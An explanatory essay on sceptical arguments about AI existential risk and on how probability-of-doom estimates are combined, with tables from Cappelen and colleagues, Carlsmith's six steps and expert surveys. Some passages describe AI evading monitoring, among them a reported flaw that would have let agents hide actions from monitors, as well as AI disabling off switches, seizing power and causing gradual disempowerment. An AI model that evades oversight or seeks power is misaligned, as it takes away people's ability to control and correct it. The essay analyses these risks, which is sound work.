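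The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies released their models six months later, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to copy them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *How to pace the US frontier* and add that China would have less to steal.

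This is a good argument for a slowdown of some months, which the United States could probably begin alone. It doesn't support a permanent ban, because China would eventually catch up and could then continue on its own, even with nobody left to copy.

### Detecting and disabling dangerous systems

Even if nobody stops development, people could survive by catching dangerous systems in time. Researchers hope to build off switches that a misaligned system cannot disable, and lie detectors that compare a model's output with what its internal workings represent as true.

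Cappelen and his co-authors object that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human operator or the switch itself. Safeguards would therefore have to become more reliable as systems become more powerful. For humanity to have a 90% chance of surviving 3,000 years, the yearly risk of fatal failure could be no higher than about 1 in 28,000. Like their point about the danger from states, this objection is much weaker over the decades that most forecasts cover.

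One reply is that stronger AI will also build stronger safeguards. The three philosophers expect the dangers to exceed the safeguards at some times and not at others, so humanity would have to survive every period in which they did. They also expect companies to use up any margin of safety. A company with a perfectly controlled system could give up a little control for a large gain in power, and would be tempted to do so.

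Oversight at OpenAI is still far from the required standard. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not checked the fixes. Finding the flaw was a success for oversight, but it also makes a clean record from before the review weaker evidence than it seemed.

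### Harm that sets off no alarm

The most serious objection to the argument from correction is that there may be no clear warning. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

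She imagines a world in 2035 where nobody can tell real recordings from fake ones, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and AI designs financial products that few people understand. Each problem looks manageable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, and a society that no longer trusts its institutions cannot cope.

Vredenburgh uses banks to explain why early accidents might not help people act in time. For decades before a financial crisis, banks can reduce the cash they hold without any obvious effect, because a bank that runs short can borrow from another. The system absorbs these small failures, so they don't lead to stricter rules. By the time a failure is too big to absorb, every bank is fragile. She adds that a limit on AI's abilities would not remove this kind of risk, which comes from the widespread use of connected systems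 rather than from one extremely powerful machine.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and others, describes how people could lose their influence gradually and permanently. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation. That reason weakens if AI supplies most of what people used to supply. Each step, such as replacing an employee or an official with a cheaper AI, may benefit whoever takes it. Every AI could do exactly as its owner asked, so there would be no malfunction to learn from.

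Sceptics reply that institutions adapt to slow change, and that slow diffusion would give them time. Kasirzadeh's scenario also depends on institutions doing remarkably little about a long series of visible harms, and a blackout across three continents would be terrible but not necessarily permanent. She gives no probability for the scenario, and acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which early signals would show that a society was close to its limit.

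Central banks run stress tests to estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh suggests developing similar tests for the risks of AI. Stress tests are evidence that institutions learn, but they became important only after the 2008 crisis. Kasirzadeh offers climate change as a comparison. Scientists warned about it decades ago, and governments still acted slowly.

The sceptics' reply works best for harms that people can see and still have the power to resist. Mass unemployment would appear in monthly statistics, and politicians would lose their seats over it. A gradual loss of influence is harder to measure, and it weakens the voters and workers who would have to reverse it. Slower progress gives them more time, but it also makes the changes in any single year less likely to alarm them.

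## How the sceptical arguments combine into a probability of doom

A sceptic can expect governments to fail to stop AI, or expect training to go wrong, and still think doom unlikely. Doom requires every protection to fail, so the sceptic multiplies together the chances of each failing, and several mediocre protections can combine to give quite good protection. The strength of that combined protection depends on whether they tend to fail together, and on whether the calculation has left anything out.

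### Multiplying the chances of failure

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne take their four survival stories in order: technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. For each, they ask how likely it is to fail if all the earlier ones have failed. P(doom) is the product of these four probabilities. If each is 50%, P(doom) is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If each is 10%, P(doom) is 0.01%.

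They illustrate the method with five imaginary people. The middle columns give each person's chance that a protection works, assuming the protections to its left have failed.

| Imaginary person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
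| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist in each protection, but the pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the optimist's. Reasonable people who differ a little at each stage can therefore reach very different estimates of P(doom).

The three philosophers think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least about 5%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus saves humanity. That leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, so P(doom) is below 5% only if alignment or oversight would then have a more than 75% chance of working.

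This argument succeeds against a P(doom) of 0.01%, but not against every low figure. Someone who gives each protection a 53% chance of working gets a P(doom) just below 5%, and 69% for each brings it below 1%. Neither level of confidence sounds unreasonable. But each chance assumes that the earlier protections have failed, so a sceptic who is 69% sure of oversight must be that sure even if the science was easy enough, nobody managed a ban, and alignment had already failed. Oversight probably wouldn't work well in those conditions either.

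A sceptical argument that raises a protection's chance of working by a given number of percentage points lowers P(doom) more if that protection was already more likely to work. Raising the chance from 50% to 75% halves P(doom), while raising it from 10% to 35% cuts P(doom) by only 28%.

### When one cause weakens several protections

Suppose there is a 50% chance of an all-out race between companies and countries. Each of the four protections fails 90% of the time in a race and 10% of the time without one. Each therefore fails half the time on average, so someone who treated them as independent would put the chance that all four fail at 6.25%. But the true figure is the average of 65.6% (with a race) and 0.01% (without), which is about 33%.

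The race also makes it more likely that all four protections work or all four fail. Only the higher chance that all four fail changes P(doom), because one working protection is enough. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same problem for alignment techniques, since combining them adds little protection if the same thing defeats them all.

The method can handle this if people estimate each protection's chance of failure given that the earlier ones have failed, rather than on its own. In the race example, a race is more likely than not once the technical plateau has failed, so the next protection has an 82% chance of failing. For the last two, the chances are 89% and 90%. Multiplying these three figures by the original 50% gives the correct answer of 33%.

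### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* lists the steps that would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe by 2070. It gives each step a probability, assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Developers can build, at a reasonable price, AI that plans well and understands power | 65% |
| They have good reasons to use it | 80% |
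| Making it safe is much harder than making something dangerous but tempting | 40% |
| Some of it grabs power and does more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This goes on until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good | 40% |
| The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the individual probabilities are enough to double the product. Raising both 65% figures to 75%, the 80% to 92% and both 40% figures to 46% gives 10.4%. A sceptic could halve the original estimate with similarly small reductions.

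A long chain of steps can make almost anything look improbable. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all happening. That holds if the 80% figures are correct, but people often estimate the chance of each step without imagining that the earlier ones have happened. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seizing power, many of today's reassuring assumptions would have proved wrong, and the next step should look more likely than it does now.

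A chain also leaves out other routes to doom. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that some routes to catastrophe bypass particular safeguards. An AI that helps a terrorist make a weapon may be following its instructions perfectly. Carlsmith's chain covers neither this case nor a gradual loss of human influence to obedient machines. If those other routes had an independent 3% chance of ending in doom, his original 5% would rise to about 8%.

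Dung concludes from this that adding up the ways we could be destroyed gives a lower bound on P(doom), because people will miss some of them. Estimating P(doom) from the ways we could survive gives an upper bound for the same reason. He suggests making both estimates and looking for the true value between them. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

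Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method with guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter as reasons the friend might stay away. You might have missed something, but it would be odd if the actual reason weren't on the list. The comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because people know from experience why friends miss parties but have no experience of a civilisation surviving superintelligence.

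Dung's bounds are also only as accurate as the probabilities people put in. If someone is too optimistic about each survival story on a list, the resulting probability of doom is too low to be an upper bound. Carlsmith's figure for 2070 and a figure for the next few thousand years also can't be the two ends of one range, because they cover different periods.

### Uncertainty about the inputs

Any estimate of the chance that a protection will fail, such as 50%, is uncertain. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates uses a statistical model to show that accounting for this uncertainty shifts most of the probability towards low levels of risk.

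Suppose, for example, that each of four protections is either good (it fails 10% of the time) or bad (it fails 90% of the time), with an even chance of each, and that these chances are independent. There are 16 equally likely combinations. P(doom) is below 1% in the 11 combinations with at least two good protections, and 66% in the one where all four are bad. The average across all 16 is exactly 6.25%.

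We may well live in a world where doom is very unlikely, but we don't know which world we are in, so someone deciding now should use the average risk across all of them. The result matters more to someone who can pay for research to find out. If a test showed that we were in one of the 11 fairly safe combinations, people could save a lot of effort, and if it showed that all four protections were bad, they would know that they had to act.

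### What the experts say

Experts' estimates vary about as much as the imaginary ones. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives figures from two studies, one of them with 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey of researchers. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) describes a project in which AI systems make the forecasts.

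| Who estimated | What they estimated | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine expert forecasters | AI kills most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% |
| Study with 89 superforecasters | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Study with 89 superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | Not stated | Median 10%; middle half from 1% to 25% |
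| AI forecasters | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% |

These estimates differ partly because the questions differ. Killing a tenth of humanity is easier than killing everyone, and a forecast to 2200 covers a century more than one to 2100. But the researchers were all answering the same question, and a quarter of them said 1% or less while another quarter said 25% or more.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. They spent about two months reading, debating and questioning each other. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

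The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as a collapse of the population or of human well-being, and the median worried expert gave 40%. So these sceptics mostly doubted that disaster would come this century, because they expected progress to be slow. Many of their reasons for calm will no longer hold if progress is fast.

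The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how common either view is. Because nearly all the superforecasters were in the sceptical group, the experiment also can't separate doubts about AI from the habits of a profession that does well by predicting that dramatic change won't happen.

Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two broad outlooks. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or they may not have learned the vocabulary because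 they already found the subject silly.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones, and compared nearly every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one. In 82% of the pairs, a person could not consistently believe both conclusions. For arguments about AI and jobs, the figure was 37%.

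The two sides disagreed about causes and predictions, but rarely about present facts or whether extinction would be bad. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the state of the technology but not about how fast it will improve or whether people could recover from its failures. The sample is one podcast's guests, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be their real ones. Still, the pattern is mildly encouraging, because evidence can settle a dispute about causes more easily than a dispute about values.

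### Whether the number means anything

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless". Writers in Breakthrough Journal are suspicious of the assumptions and mathematics that produce "seemingly precise" claims about catastrophe. Their example is a 2025 RAND study, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough warheads, but said an AI might secretly make enough greenhouse gas to kill everyone. They reasonably ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't make more warheads.

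Narayanan and Kapoor make the most careful case against relying on P(doom) estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that they reposted in 2026. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases from which to estimate the chance of extinction by AI. Astronomers can use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and expressing it as a percentage makes it look more scientific than it is.

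They object to governments using these particular numbers to restrict what people do. A government that bans the open release of AI models, for instance, should be able to give the people who lose out a reason, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't count as one. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's projects.

That is hard to dispute as a rule for governments, but it applies to low numbers as much as high ones. If there is no sound basis for 10%, there is none for 0.1% either, and a government that does nothing is relying on the risk being small. Hegemon's *We’re all going to die?* suggests a sensible compromise, allowing the percentages as long as everyone understands that they express confidence and aren't like lottery odds.

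The forecasting record gives some support to numbers of this kind. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has shown that some people are reliably better than others at predicting political and economic events, and we know this only because they gave definite probabilities with deadlines. But most of those events were a year or so away. The low figure for extinction in the table comes from the 2022 tournament whose forecasters badly underestimated AI at the Mathematical Olympiad. That error suggests that their low estimates of danger may rest partly on having expected slow progress, though it doesn't show that the estimates are wrong.

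Harford notes that nobody can score a forecast of extinction by waiting to see whether it comes true. Forecasters in an AI project involving Tetlock try to get round this by also predicting smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths. Those forecasts will show who understands ordinary accidents, but someone could be good at predicting those and hopeless at predicting what a superintelligence would do.

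Harford also complains that a number can be accurate and useless. He describes a computer company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't foresee that people would want it in laptops instead of the company's mainframes. This is a good objection to a bare P(doom), but a weaker one to the calculations above, because you can use their parts to decide what to work on. For example, someone who favours alignment should spend money on different things from someone who favours a cultural plateau.

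### Who has to prove what

Some sceptics say they don't need a number, because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In terms of probability, this means starting with a low estimate and raising it only as far as the evidence justifies. Suppose you begin with a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI will destroy humanity this century. You then see evidence that is 50 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Your estimate should rise to about 5%, so even strong evidence leaves you thinking it probably won't happen.

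The final probability depends on the starting figure, and people disagree about that as much as about P(doom) itself. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, which is a reason to start low. But nobody would be here to record it if one had, and no earlier technology could make plans. People who expect doom think the extraordinary claim is that humans will stay in charge of machines far more capable than themselves.

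Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* uses the example of the atomic bomb. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose heat faster than the reactions could produce it, and the first test went ahead in 1945.

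The article argues that people who warn about AI should show the same discipline. But the scientists took it on themselves to show that the test was safe before they ran it, rather than calling the burning of the atmosphere an extraordinary claim and leaving the worriers to prove it. AI companies can't yet show that their systems are safe, because they have nothing comparable to Bethe's physics. Dung seems right that neither side's position should be accepted by default.

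### Why a few per cent can justify precautions

A sceptic who puts P(doom) at 2% thinks humanity will almost certainly be fine. But a 2% chance that all eight billion people die amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and we don't usually ignore dangers that large.

If a safety programme removed a twentieth of that 2% risk, each person's chance of dying would fall by 0.1 percentage points. American government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. On that basis, the programme would be worth about $10,000 to each American, or $3.4 trillion in all. A very firm sceptic who put P(doom) a hundred times lower, at 0.02%, could still want to pay for the programme, because it would be worth $34 billion.

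Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model of how much a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would give up to avoid an AI takeover that might end in extinction. The planner would give up a great deal even when the risk was low, and might prefer not to build the AI at all if the risk could not be reduced to zero. The main exception is when people's enjoyment of extra wealth has no limit, because a large enough fortune could then outweigh a chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would give up a lot for safety.

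This reasoning can be abused. Homeland Security News Wire warns that almost any sacrifice looks acceptable when the alternative is extinction. The remedy is to weigh how much a measure would reduce the risk against what would be sacrificed for it, because a measure that doesn't reduce the risk has no value, however terrible extinction would be.

Measures to prevent doom can also lead to deaths by delaying the benefits of AI. Suppose advanced AI would save five million people a year through better medicine, and a ten-year ban would halve the risk of doom. The ban would lead to 50 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Counting only people alive now, it would save 80 million lives on average if P(doom) is 2%, but only 40 million if P(doom) is 1%, so it is worth having only in the first case. The ban is easier to justify if future generations count too. For a measure with such a large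 downside, the difference between 1% and 2% matters, and nobody can estimate P(doom) that precisely.

A rough estimate of P(doom) is enough to decide on cheap measures. If outside inspection of AI companies is worth its cost at any P(doom) above 0.1%, then people who say 2% and people who say 20% should both support it, without having to settle who is right. Many sceptics support such measures. Breakthrough Journal is dismissive of talk of extinction, but it calls for companies and governments to address the risk of people misusing AI, because a nuclear war that AI helped to cause would be unthinkable even if it left survivors.

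A low P(doom) may also depend on the precautions that people use it to argue against. A commenter on Hanania's article points out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to regulate AI before it becomes dangerous. If you think the risk is 2% because you expect good laws, you can't use the 2% to show that we don't need those laws. Before using someone's estimate to decide on a policy, it helps to ask what the estimate would be without that policy.
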